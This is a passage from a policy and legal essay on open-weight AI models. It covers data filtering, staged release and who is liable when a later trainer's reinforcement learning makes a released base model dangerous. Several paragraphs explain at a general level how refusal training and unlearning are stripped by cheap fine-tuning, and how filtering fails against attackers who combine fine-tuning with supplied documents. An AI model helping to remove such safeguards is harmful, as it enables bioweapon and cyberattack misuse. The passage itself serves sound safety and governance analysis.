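Alibaba has also treated large and small models differently. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company launched its new flagship on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba had published an earlier flagship of the same size, Qwen3.8-Max, under a licence that restricted commercial use, according to @IT. In early December it released the weights of a much smaller model from the new family, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

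Alibaba may have closed Qwen4-Max for commercial reasons, since customers now have to pay the company to use it. It may also have had political reasons. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg, link the recent caution of several Chinese developers to a draft export ban that China's Ministry of Commerce announced in October 2026. The ban would cover AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and "world-leading" language models could face limits on use abroad. Alibaba presented the launch partly in terms of safety. According to Stan, the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data on finding and fixing flaws, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

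Keeping the flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed puts its weights out of T's reach, but T could still pay for access, collect the model's answers and train the small open model on them. Such distillation can add abilities that the small model lacked, as DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models showed. Alibaba would at least have a chance to notice, because T's requests would pass through its servers.

### Filtering the pretraining data

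R can also change what it publishes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews the available measures and rates two as especially important. One is choosing the training data carefully, which makes the published model less dangerous. The other, giving auditors full access to the weights, lets them test what fine-tuning would do but doesn't make the model itself less dangerous.

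The Deep Ignorance experiments filtered pretraining documents in two stages. O'Brien and colleagues first searched each document for terms linked to dangerous biology, and more than 90 percent contained too few to need further checking. They could then use a small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to select which of the rest to remove. The strictest filter skipped this second stage and removed every document the search had caught, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The researchers still saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

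The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 GPU-hours. V3-Base's training text was about 27 times as long. Filtering it at the same speed would take about 77,000 GPU-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost about $155,000, which is under 3 percent of the cost of training the base. R could afford that in either case, but knowing which text to remove is harder.

There is good reason to expect filtering to remain effective against reasoning RL, because RL needs some correct answers to reinforce. A run the size of R1-Zero's produces about 5.3 million answers. If the base model solves a kind of task once in 1,000 attempts, T's run will contain about 5,000 correct answers that training can build on. If filtering reduces the rate to one in a million, the run will contain about five, which is very little to learn from. T would also need a program that can recognise correct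 answers, which laboratory biology often lacks.

This is an inference from how RL works. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on biological text, not with RL. T would probably start that way too, then use RL to make the model reliable.

Because a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, O'Brien and colleagues added a second safeguard, which trains the model's internal processing to break down on dangerous topics. This helped against information in the prompt, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant documents. T's RL could make this weakness worse by training the model to search the web and make better use of what it finds.

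### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering is less promising against computer attacks. Colville reports that Moonshot took great care to remove dangerous hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Moonshot says this lowered the model's cybersecurity ability by 9.5 percentage points, but the model still scored 81 on the company's internal cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 33 for its predecessor.

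If the 9.5 points refer to the same benchmark, the unfiltered model would have scored about 90, and filtering would have cancelled roughly a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. Moonshot's explanation is that better coding data in general also made the model better at cybersecurity.

A model learns about a particular pathogen mostly from text about pathogens, so a developer can remove much of that text and keep the rest of biology. Breaking into a computer requires understanding how programs work and fail, which a model learns from ordinary code. To prevent that, R would have to remove so much code that its model would be of little use to programmers. Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, who called the removal of attack material a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

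T's RL would probably undo much of what Moonshot gained. Kimi K3.1 Pro already succeeds at many cybersecurity tasks, and a program can check whether an attack on a practice system has worked. RL works well under those conditions. Artificial Analysis found that the model didn't refuse any of its questions on safety grounds, so T would have had no refusals to remove first.

Moonshot's argument for publishing anyway was that more defenders would have a tool for finding and repairing flaws, rather than only a few companies with closed models. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk depends on whether defenders or attackers get to the flaws first, which Moonshot could have influenced through the order in which it gave people access.

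### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access first and widens it in steps. Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example, though their judgement isn't independent, because the model's developer, Z.AI, helped to write their framework. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened it to more people, including through its paid online service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. According to Ding and Anderson, the company also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August 2026.

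This gives defenders a head start, because they can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers get the model. Once the weights are public, the staging no longer affects what T can do. T can train GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the original model missed, and the security partners will have had no warning of them.

R could give defenders a better head start by letting them use an enhanced model. If R has done worst-case fine-tuning in cybersecurity, it already has a model closer than the base to what T might publish. Vetted defenders could use that model on R's servers for a few months before R releases the base. R would have to keep a dangerous model for longer, so this makes sense only if R can protect it well.

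R could also let outsiders do RL on its base without handing over the weights, through a service like Thinking Machines' Tinker. R would then see which tasks people train on and how much the model improves, information it lacks when it tries to imitate a later trainer. An honest T might accept this arrangement, but a T with something to hide would wait for R to release the weights.

A long delay doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has been careful. @IT reports that the time between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards business decisions. To judge whether a developer was careful, outsiders would need to know what it did during the delay.

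### Withholding only the base model

R might publish a finished chat model without releasing the base model. When Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in 2025, it published base versions of the smaller models but not of the two largest, which had 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. Anyone who wanted to train those further had to start from the post-trained versions.

That is a small obstacle. A chat model still contains what it learned in pretraining, and T can remove its refusals cheaply, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. DeepCoder's developers also started from a post-trained model. R's post-training may leave fewer capabilities for T to add, but only because R has already added the others.

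If developers withheld their base models, researchers would lose more than T would. Most experiments on what RL does to a model depend on comparing the base with its trained version. Without the base, outsiders would find it much harder to work out how much of a dangerous ability came from pretraining, which is a large part of the question of who should answer for it.

Withholding the base has one advantage. R would have to post-train the model itself before publishing anything, so the model it tests would be closer to the one U eventually uses. But R can get the same benefit by post-training a private copy, testing it, and then deciding whether to publish the base.

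### Safeguards that later training removes

Several other measures do little against T:

- *Refusal training* disappears easily. Some methods try to make it more durable, but the UK AI Security Institute found that people can undo the current ones with dozens of training examples in a matter of minutes. Tse and colleagues describe methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge that failed after training on as few as ten unrelated examples.
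- *Filters supplied with the model* can prevent accidents and stop unskilled users, and honest companies can build them into products. Anyone else can switch them off.
- *Licence terms* can forbid dangerous uses or require T to run tests. They may well influence a T with a business to protect, as in the large case. They won't stop someone who plans a crime.
- *Withdrawing the model* slows its spread if the hosting sites cooperate. R can also publish a safer and better replacement, so that fewer people have a reason to use the old one. Neither step affects someone who has kept a copy.

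Filtering is the only measure, short of withholding the weights, shown by good evidence to stay effective when someone trains the published model further. That evidence covers only biology and small models. R would have to decide whether to filter before pretraining, long before it knows how capable the base model will be. If R finds in its final tests that a later trainer could make the base model dangerous, it can retrain the model at great expense, delay the release or withhold the weights.

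### The letter of July 2026

Governments may not leave this decision to the developers. In July 2026 Moonshot published Kimi K3, which came much closer to the best closed models than earlier open-weight models had. Less than a week later, the White House accused Chinese companies of improperly distilling American models and hinted that it might ban American firms from using Chinese ones, according to @IT. Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, then posted an open letter against restrictions on open models.

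The signatories included Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined the next day, but Anthropic did not sign. CBS News counted more than 70 companies, and @IT reports that the number reached 235 by the end of that week.

In the letter, the companies acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. Their main argument was that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Open models also let more people find and repair flaws.

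Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a blog post a few days later. He disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that it seemed "at least as likely" that "the opposite will be true". Anthropic has long argued that open-weight models lack adequate protection against misuse in cyberattacks and biology.

On both sides, the companies' principles match their financial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and Anthropic loses customers to free models of similar quality. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they are a reason to judge the arguments by the evidence instead of by the number of signatures.

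The attack on Hugging Face supports the signatories' argument. Closed models refused to help with parts of the company's investigation, and it turned to an open-weight model, which @IT identifies as one of the GLM family. A defender in the middle of an attack may have no time to persuade an AI company that its requests are legitimate. But according to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. In the same year, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News explains that Anthropic could detect this and ban the accounts partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If those people had downloaded an open model, its developer would probably never have known what they were doing.

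These incidents suggest that access to a closed model can fail when a defender needs it, and that developers who publish weights give up a way of catching criminals. They don't show whether open weights help attackers or defenders more overall.

The two sides disagree less about R's duties than they seem to. The letter opposes a ban, and requiring R to test its base model before release would not be a ban. A company could sign the letter and still support worst-case fine-tuning or a period of early access for defenders. The argument about defence even supports such a period, since defenders gain most if they get the model before attackers do.

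The argument is also about computers, where a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. If T's version of R's model helped someone make a pathogen, defenders with the same model might use it to work on a vaccine, but they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

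## Liability when someone else's training leads to harm

Suppose R tests and publishes a base model, T improves it with reasoning RL, and U uses T's version to kill people. U is plainly to blame, but may be dead, in prison or penniless. The victims' families will want to know whether T or R has to pay them, and the state may want to punish whoever made the attack possible. Most of the law they could rely on comes from older cases about fires, burglaries and factory machines.

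### Three meanings of responsibility

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who was responsible for his passengers' safety, but got drunk and was responsible for the loss of his ship. The first "responsible" refers to the duties of his job, and the second to what he caused. When a court later finds him responsible, it means that the law can punish him or make him pay compensation.

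People who argue about open-weight models often run these meanings together. R and T could each owe any of the following:

- *A duty beforehand*, such as testing what later training could add. R can break this duty even if no harm ever follows.
- *An explanation afterwards* of what it tested, what it found and why it published. Hart noted that to "answer" for something originally meant to rebut an accusation. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), Antony Duff argued that someone may have to answer for an act and still escape liability by giving a good enough answer.
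- *Compensation or a penalty.* Compensation goes to the victims and a penalty to the state, and the law can impose either without the other.

If R ran a thorough trial and found nothing alarming, it has met its duty, but it still owes the public an explanation when people die. It would owe no compensation under a rule based on fault, but it might under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. R could also owe the victims nothing if it skipped a trial that would have found nothing, though a regulator might still fine it.

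### When someone else chooses to do the harm

R's most obvious defence is that U did it. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives the classic account of this defence. In one example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are dying, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker didn't, because a free, deliberate and informed act by another person who isn't working with the first breaks the causal chain.

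U's attack fits this description, but T's training fits it less well. An honest T trains the model freely and deliberately, but doesn't know what U will do with it. So U's choice is the main thing protecting R from liability, and it protects T just as much. Anyone who wants to move liability from R to T needs a different argument, unless T built the model for criminals.

The defence that someone else caused the harm fails when the defendant had a duty to guard against that person's act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole the owner's jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because he should have locked the door to keep thieves out.

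American law has a similar exception. Under section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, and section 34 applies the same limit when someone else's intervening act helps cause the harm. If R was careless because it ignored what criminals could do with an enhanced model, U's crime is one of those risks and doesn't excuse R. R also can't easily claim that such crimes were unforeseeable, since Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

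But the exception only helps victims who can show that R owed them a duty, and courts have been wary of finding one. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns sued the manufacturers for careless marketing. New York's highest court found no duty. The court thought the link from manufacturer to killer, through distributors, shops and buyers, was too remote, and it worried about unlimited liability. R could make much the same argument about T, the websites that host T's model, and U. The victims would reply that R could have learned about the danger from one test, while a gun maker can't test which buyers will turn violent.

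The victims would also have to prove that R's carelessness made a difference. In the small case, R could show that U might have used DeepSeek's R1 instead, and the claim may fail on that point alone. In the large case, there may have been no comparable model to download, but the victims would still need evidence that proper testing would have led R to filter its data, delay the release or withhold the model.

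### Altered machines

Courts have long dealt with products that someone changed after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had bought a moulding machine with a safety gate that kept workers' hands away from the moving parts. The gate got in the way of a product the company wanted to make, so the company cut a hole in the gate. Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old worker, put his hand through the hole, and the machine crushed his hand.

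A jury put 40 percent of the blame on the manufacturer, but New York's highest court threw out the verdict. The court held that the machine was safe when it left the factory and that a manufacturer doesn't have to design a product that nobody can abuse. The claim failed even though Robinson's lawyers had argued that the manufacturer knew or should have known that the gate didn't suit the buyer's work.

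The same court softened the rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). Luis Liriano, also 17, lost a hand in a meat grinder at a grocery store after his employer removed the safety guard. Hobart, the manufacturer, knew that buyers were removing the guards, but the grinder carried no warning against using it without one. The court decided that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn about a foreseeable alteration, even when *Robinson* protects it from a claim about the design. A warning costs far less than a redesign, and the manufacturer often learns about dangerous alterations before its customers do. Hobart lost when the case returned to the federal courts. The jury had attributed 5 percent of the liability to Hobart and 95 percent to the employer.

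By analogy, *Robinson* would protect R if its base model was acceptably safe when released and T's training made it dangerous. *Liriano* would require R to tell T about the risks it knows of, for example that RL on laboratory protocols raised the model's biology scores to a worrying level. An honest T could use that warning to choose its training data more carefully or test its own model before publishing, but U would ignore the warning or see it as a reason to use R's model.

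R might also compare its base model to a component. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a component supplier is liable if a defect in the component caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting the component into a product and this made the product defective. Someone who sells a sound valve, for example, isn't liable for a badly designed boiler. R would therefore be safe if it only published the weights, but less so if its engineers helped T plan the training.

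The US Supreme Court has gone further in maritime cases. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had sold the Navy equipment that needed asbestos parts to work, and the Navy added those parts later. The court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part that the manufacturer knows is likely to make the whole dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise the danger. A base model needs further training before most people can use it, but it doesn't need training in biology or hacking, so people harmed by those capabilities would get only a little help from *DeVries*.

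### Where models don't fit

None of these cases fits a base model very well. The moulding machine in *Robinson* was safe when finished, and the buyer made it unsafe. A base model is published for others to change, so T's alteration is a normal use of it. T also adds ability to a model that had few safeguards to begin with, whereas someone who strips out refusals removes a guard.

The injuries are different too. Robinson and Liriano were hurt by accident on the job, and a working gate or guard would have prevented their injuries. U hurts people on purpose with a model that does what U asks, so it isn't obvious that the model is defective. T can also give its altered model to everyone, whereas an altered grinder stays in one shop.

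American courts may not treat a model as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. A model produces text, as an author does, but it can also control other software and carry out an attack. Victims would have a better argument for product liability if the model carried out the attack than if it only produced text.

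### The European directive

European law has settled part of this question. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, and it holds manufacturers strictly liable. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Older releases such as V3-Base remain under the 1985 directive.

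Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. If U's attack shuts down a hospital and patients die, their families could sue under it, but a company whose servers U wipes could not.

#### Is the model defective?

The victims' greatest difficulty is proving a defect. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, extend foreseeable use to some misuse, but describe it as use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which excludes murder.

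The victims could instead compare the model to software with a security flaw. Under Article 13, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability because a third party's act contributed to the harm, and the recitals give the exploitation of a security flaw as an example. The victims would still have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect an AI model to resist criminal use, even though anyone can switch off its safeguards. Their claim would be much easier to make if the model had attacked a network without anyone asking it to.

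Other provisions help the victims. If they make a plausible claim, R has to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test results. If R refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the victims show that it is likely.

#### Substantial modification and control

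If T's model is defective, the next question is which company made it so. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accordingly describes product liability as falling on those who deploy modified models. The definitions, however, leave R more exposed than this natural reading suggests.

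Where product-safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's "original performance, purpose or type" in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. T's training would probably meet both conditions if R never considered it. But if R did a careful worst-case trial and recorded in its risk assessment that RL could produce such a gain, T could argue that R foresaw the change and that the modification therefore wasn't substantial. T may still count as a manufacturer because it developed a product of its own, but R would have a weaker case that T's model had replaced R's. A court should avoid a reading that rewards R for leaving later training out of its assessment.

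Control raises a similar problem. A product counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" its modification. Open licences expressly authorise modification, so on a literal reading R controls every modification its licence allows and loses the defence that the defect arose after release. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of other products merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But that passage is about integration, and a licence that expressly permits modification does more than fail to prohibit it.

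Control also includes the ability to supply updates. R can publish a corrected model but can't install it on anyone's machine, and Tse and colleagues stress that such fixes work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. It would therefore be odd to say that R still controls T's copy.

If R isn't in control, it can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist at release. T can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. These defences depend on the same experiments as the dispute over whose capability it is. T could show that the base model produced the same dangerous answer at least once in 256 attempts, and R could reply that the answer came up too rarely for anyone to use. RL adjusts parameters throughout the network, so neither can point to a separate part that T left alone.

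R could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when R published the model. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what R itself knew, and member states may exclude it for some products. After DeepSeek published R1's method, R would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the effect of RL.

#### The exemption for open-source software

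The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a base model for research would normally qualify for this exemption, but a company might not, even if it charges nothing, because the directive covers free products supplied in the course of business. Alibaba sells cloud computing and DeepSeek sells access to its models, so victims could argue that free weights are part of a commercial strategy. Open weights may also not count as open-source software, since the recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code.

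In the small case, this could leave the victims with nobody to sue. If R is a university and T is a hobbyist who gives the model away, both are probably exempt. If T is instead a start-up that sells its model, T alone is liable, because a company that builds non-commercial open-source software into its product is also liable for that software's defects. In the large case, R and T are both likely to be commercial. If a court finds both liable for the same damage, the victims can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other.

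The directive also applies to companies outside the EU. If R is Chinese, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable alongside it. A model that people download directly may have no importer or representative there. Collecting a judgment from a foreign company is also harder than winning one.

### Bills in the United States

The United States has no equivalent law. The leading proposal is the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. PolicyRisk, which tracks bills, lists four grounds for suing a developer: negligent design, failure to warn properly, breach of an express promise about the product, and selling a product that was already dangerous. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system to include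 any "software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that meets certain conditions, so R would struggle to argue that a model falls outside the definition.

According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a deployer becomes liable if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it. T might be liable on that basis. The bill also limits a developer's strict liability after a major unauthorised change. As in Europe, R's licence could count against R here, because it authorises T's training. The National Law Review adds that a deployer can ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. That makes sense for a shop that merely resold a system, but it would be strange to drop T from the case if its training caused the danger.

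The AI LEAD Act has not become law. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and gained two more sponsors, Peter Welch and Angus King, in March 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated on 3 August, shows only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted. Unless both houses pass the AI LEAD Act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

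Members of Congress have since put forward competing proposals. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a product as its developer. Under it, R and T would be jointly liable if both contributed to the harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). At a hearing at the end of that month, Hawley promised a bill on attacks by AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). On 7 October, a House Democrat floated another draft, meant to make it easier to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp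 Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the clearest attempt to make developers answer for other people's versions of the models they release. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models" trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million.

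The developer of a covered model had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" from the model or its derivatives. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably grave. Before training began, the developer needed a written plan for testing both the model and its derivatives, including how it would assess changes made after training. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

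The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies that R controlled, which excludes anything T has downloaded. The duty to take reasonable care over derivatives had no such limit in the text. News reports sometimes applied the limit to the whole bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), for example, described liability for models that developers "directly control".

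The bill also excused R if an ordinary person could reasonably get the same information elsewhere, an exception that resembles the marginal-risk argument. A court judging whether R took reasonable care could compare R's safety plan with those of developers of similar models, few of whom test what later training could add to their models.

T took over as developer if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million. An earlier version put the line at 25 percent of the compute used for the original model, as the blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, recorded. Below the line, most people who adapted open models had no duties at all. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* gives the example of someone who starts from Meta's Llama, whose safety remains Meta's problem. The two versions would have treated the worked cases, and two variations on the large case, as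 follows:

| | T's training | Share of R's base | Final text | 25 percent version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small case | 1.7×10^23 FLOP | 5% | Nobody covered | Nobody covered |
| Large case | 10^25 FLOP | 3% | R answers | R answers |
| Large case, T's training tripled | 3×10^25 FLOP | 10% | T answers for its version | R answers |
| Large case, T's training eight times as large | 8×10^25 FLOP | 27% | T answers for its version | T answers for its version |

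A fixed threshold treats a trainer the same way whatever model it starts from, while a percentage threshold depends on how much of the work R did. Neither is a good measure of how much more dangerous T made the model. R also remained responsible for the base model itself in every version of the large case.

The final text defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy trained with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, this means a $300,000 RL run on R's large base would produce neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, because the testing duty elsewhere in the text covered modification "by any means". R would still have had to consider whether its own model materially enabled the harm.

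Only the state's Attorney General could sue under these rules. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, rising to up to 30 percent for later violations. At V3-Base's price per FLOP, the large base would cost about $500 million to train, so the penalty would be at most $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages.

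In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The small case supports him. R's base model is at about 3 percent of the bill's threshold, so neither R nor T would have had any duties under the bill, even if T's RL had made the model as dangerous as one the bill did cover. However, Newsom was objecting to where the bill drew its line, and someone could agree with him and still think that a releaser should take care over derivatives.

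### Licence terms and disclaimers

R might try to protect itself through its licence. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, lets anyone modify and redistribute the model, offers no warranty and disclaims all liability. That may well stop T from suing R, but it doesn't protect R from claims by U's victims, who never agreed to the licence. The EU directive also bars contractual limits on liability towards injured people. SB 1047 would have voided terms that shifted liability onto users, and the AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft restrict such terms.

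Other licences forbid harmful uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that these bans fit poorly with permissive open-source licences, which grant broad, unconditional rights. It proposes combining the licence with a separate use policy and the model's documentation. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, recommends responsible-use licences but warns that they may be hard to enforce.

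A ban on weapons work can count against R because it shows that R foresaw the risk. But it may help R by making T's training unauthorised, which could put the training outside R's control under the EU directive and limit R's strict liability under the AI LEAD Act. R would then have a reason to write strict terms that it never intends to enforce. A court could discourage this by asking whether R checked popular derivatives or ever acted against a breach.

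The developer who releases a model could also require anyone who trains it further to reimburse the developer for any damages. That promise might be worth a lot if the trainer is a large company, but a small trainer could pay only as much as it has.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic argument for making R pay comes largely from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Calabresi argued that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that person then has a reason to do so. (He later became a judge, and wrote the federal opinion upholding the verdict against Hobart.)

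R is often in that position. Only R can filter the pretraining data, which would cost about $155,000 for a model like V3-Base. R can also run one trial for $278,000 and publish a warning that every later trainer can use. If 100 later trainers each spent $50,000 checking for the same danger, the total would be $5 million.

The second part of the argument is that T may be unable to pay. Steven Shavell analysed this in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). Suppose T could spend $50,000 on testing its model, and this would lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The test is worth doing, because it saves

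0.0001 × $1,000,000,000 = $100,000

in expected harm. But if T's total assets are $2 million, it can't lose more than that, so the test saves T only

0.0001 × $2,000,000 = $200

T will skip the test, and making T liable hardly changes its behaviour. This describes the small case well. In the large case, T may have billions of dollars, and liability then gives it the full $100,000 incentive to test.

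The argument has limits. R's trial can't show what T will put in its own training data, which T can check more easily than anyone. R may also be a university group with little money, and a pandemic could cost more than any company owns. In either case, R would take too little care for the same reason as T. Shavell gives this as one reason to favour safety rules that apply before the harm over lawsuits afterwards.

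A bigger problem is that the developer receives only a small part of the benefit from an open release. Suppose publishing the base model is worth $5 million to the developer and $50 million to everyone else, with a 1 percent chance that someone uses a derivative to do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so the expected net gain to society is $45 million. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it expects to lose $5 million and will keep the model closed.

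This is a good reason to prefer a fault-based rule for R. R could then publish without fear of liability if it had tested properly and acted on the results, and it would pay damages if it hadn't. The drawback is that victims would get nothing from R if it had been careful and harm still occurred.

### Responsibility follows control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the open-source web software Drupal, takes the opposing view that each person should answer for the decisions they controlled. The Drupal project is responsible for how it handles security flaws in its code, including when it announces them, but not for a fraudulent website just because someone built it with that code.

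Applied to AI, this makes developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release, websites for what they show about a model's origin and the integrity of its files, and product builders for what a system can access and do. Users answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he thought one would eventually appear.

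He mentions that another team, such as T, might fine-tune the weights, but his final list of duties gives that team none. His principle clearly implies some, since T chose the problems and the rewards, could test the result and decided to publish it. Partnership on AI does list "model adapters" separately. It gives them a secondary role in filtering data and testing for misuse, and expects that they may need closer attention as their work matures.

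The control argument is fairer to R than the economic one, because R isn't liable under it merely for being rich. But it excuses R less than supporters of open weights might hope. R had full control until it published, knew that it would lose that control permanently, and could have tested first, so its lack of control afterwards doesn't excuse the decision to publish.

Buytaert's own comparison with bars supports this. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if that customer later injures someone. Although the customer controls the car, the bar controlled the last drink. Unlike the bar, which could see the customer's condition, R never meets T or U. But R can examine its own model, so its responsibility should depend on what it would have learned by testing that model.

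In the large case, the economic and control arguments support much the same result. R is liable for careless testing and release, T is liable for what it added and failed to check, and both can pay. The arguments conflict in the small case, where T controlled the training but can't cover the damage. Liability based on control alone may then leave the victims unpaid, but making R pay for all the damage would charge it for T's choices. If R was careful, neither fault nor control gives a good reason to charge it, and the victims would need another source of money. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public funds, for people who can't recover from anyone liable. A small levy on companies that publish or train powerful models could fund such a scheme.

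## Placing the duties on the later trainer

Courts deal with T only after someone has been hurt. A legislature could instead require T to test its enhanced model before publishing it, and to withhold it if the results are bad.

Much of the case for placing the duties on T rests on what T knows and can measure. T picks the problems and the rewards, so it knows whether it is training a geometry tutor or a tool for breaking into networks. T only has to consider its own training, while R would have to consider every kind that anyone might do. T can also measure the capabilities of the finished model that U will download, which R's trial can only estimate. And a duty on T leaves R free to publish a base model that most people use harmlessly.

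But T lacks some of R's information. If R removed text about pathogens from the pretraining data and didn't say so, T won't know that its biology data puts back something R removed. R may also have found in a private trial that the base improves quickly at hacking, and T might discover this only by doing the same training. A duty on T would therefore work better if R had to share what it knows.

### Three ways to regulate

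Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford examine this choice in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They compare three options:

- *Regulate later trainers directly.* T might have to register, document its changes, test the result and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification itself. But the rules would apply to a very large and varied group, including start-ups and individuals. Some would give up, and others would ignore the rules because they expected nobody to check.
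- *Regulate the original developers*, and make them allow for later training. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. But the regulator couldn't act against T, and a company might set up a subsidiary to do training that the parent company isn't allowed to do.
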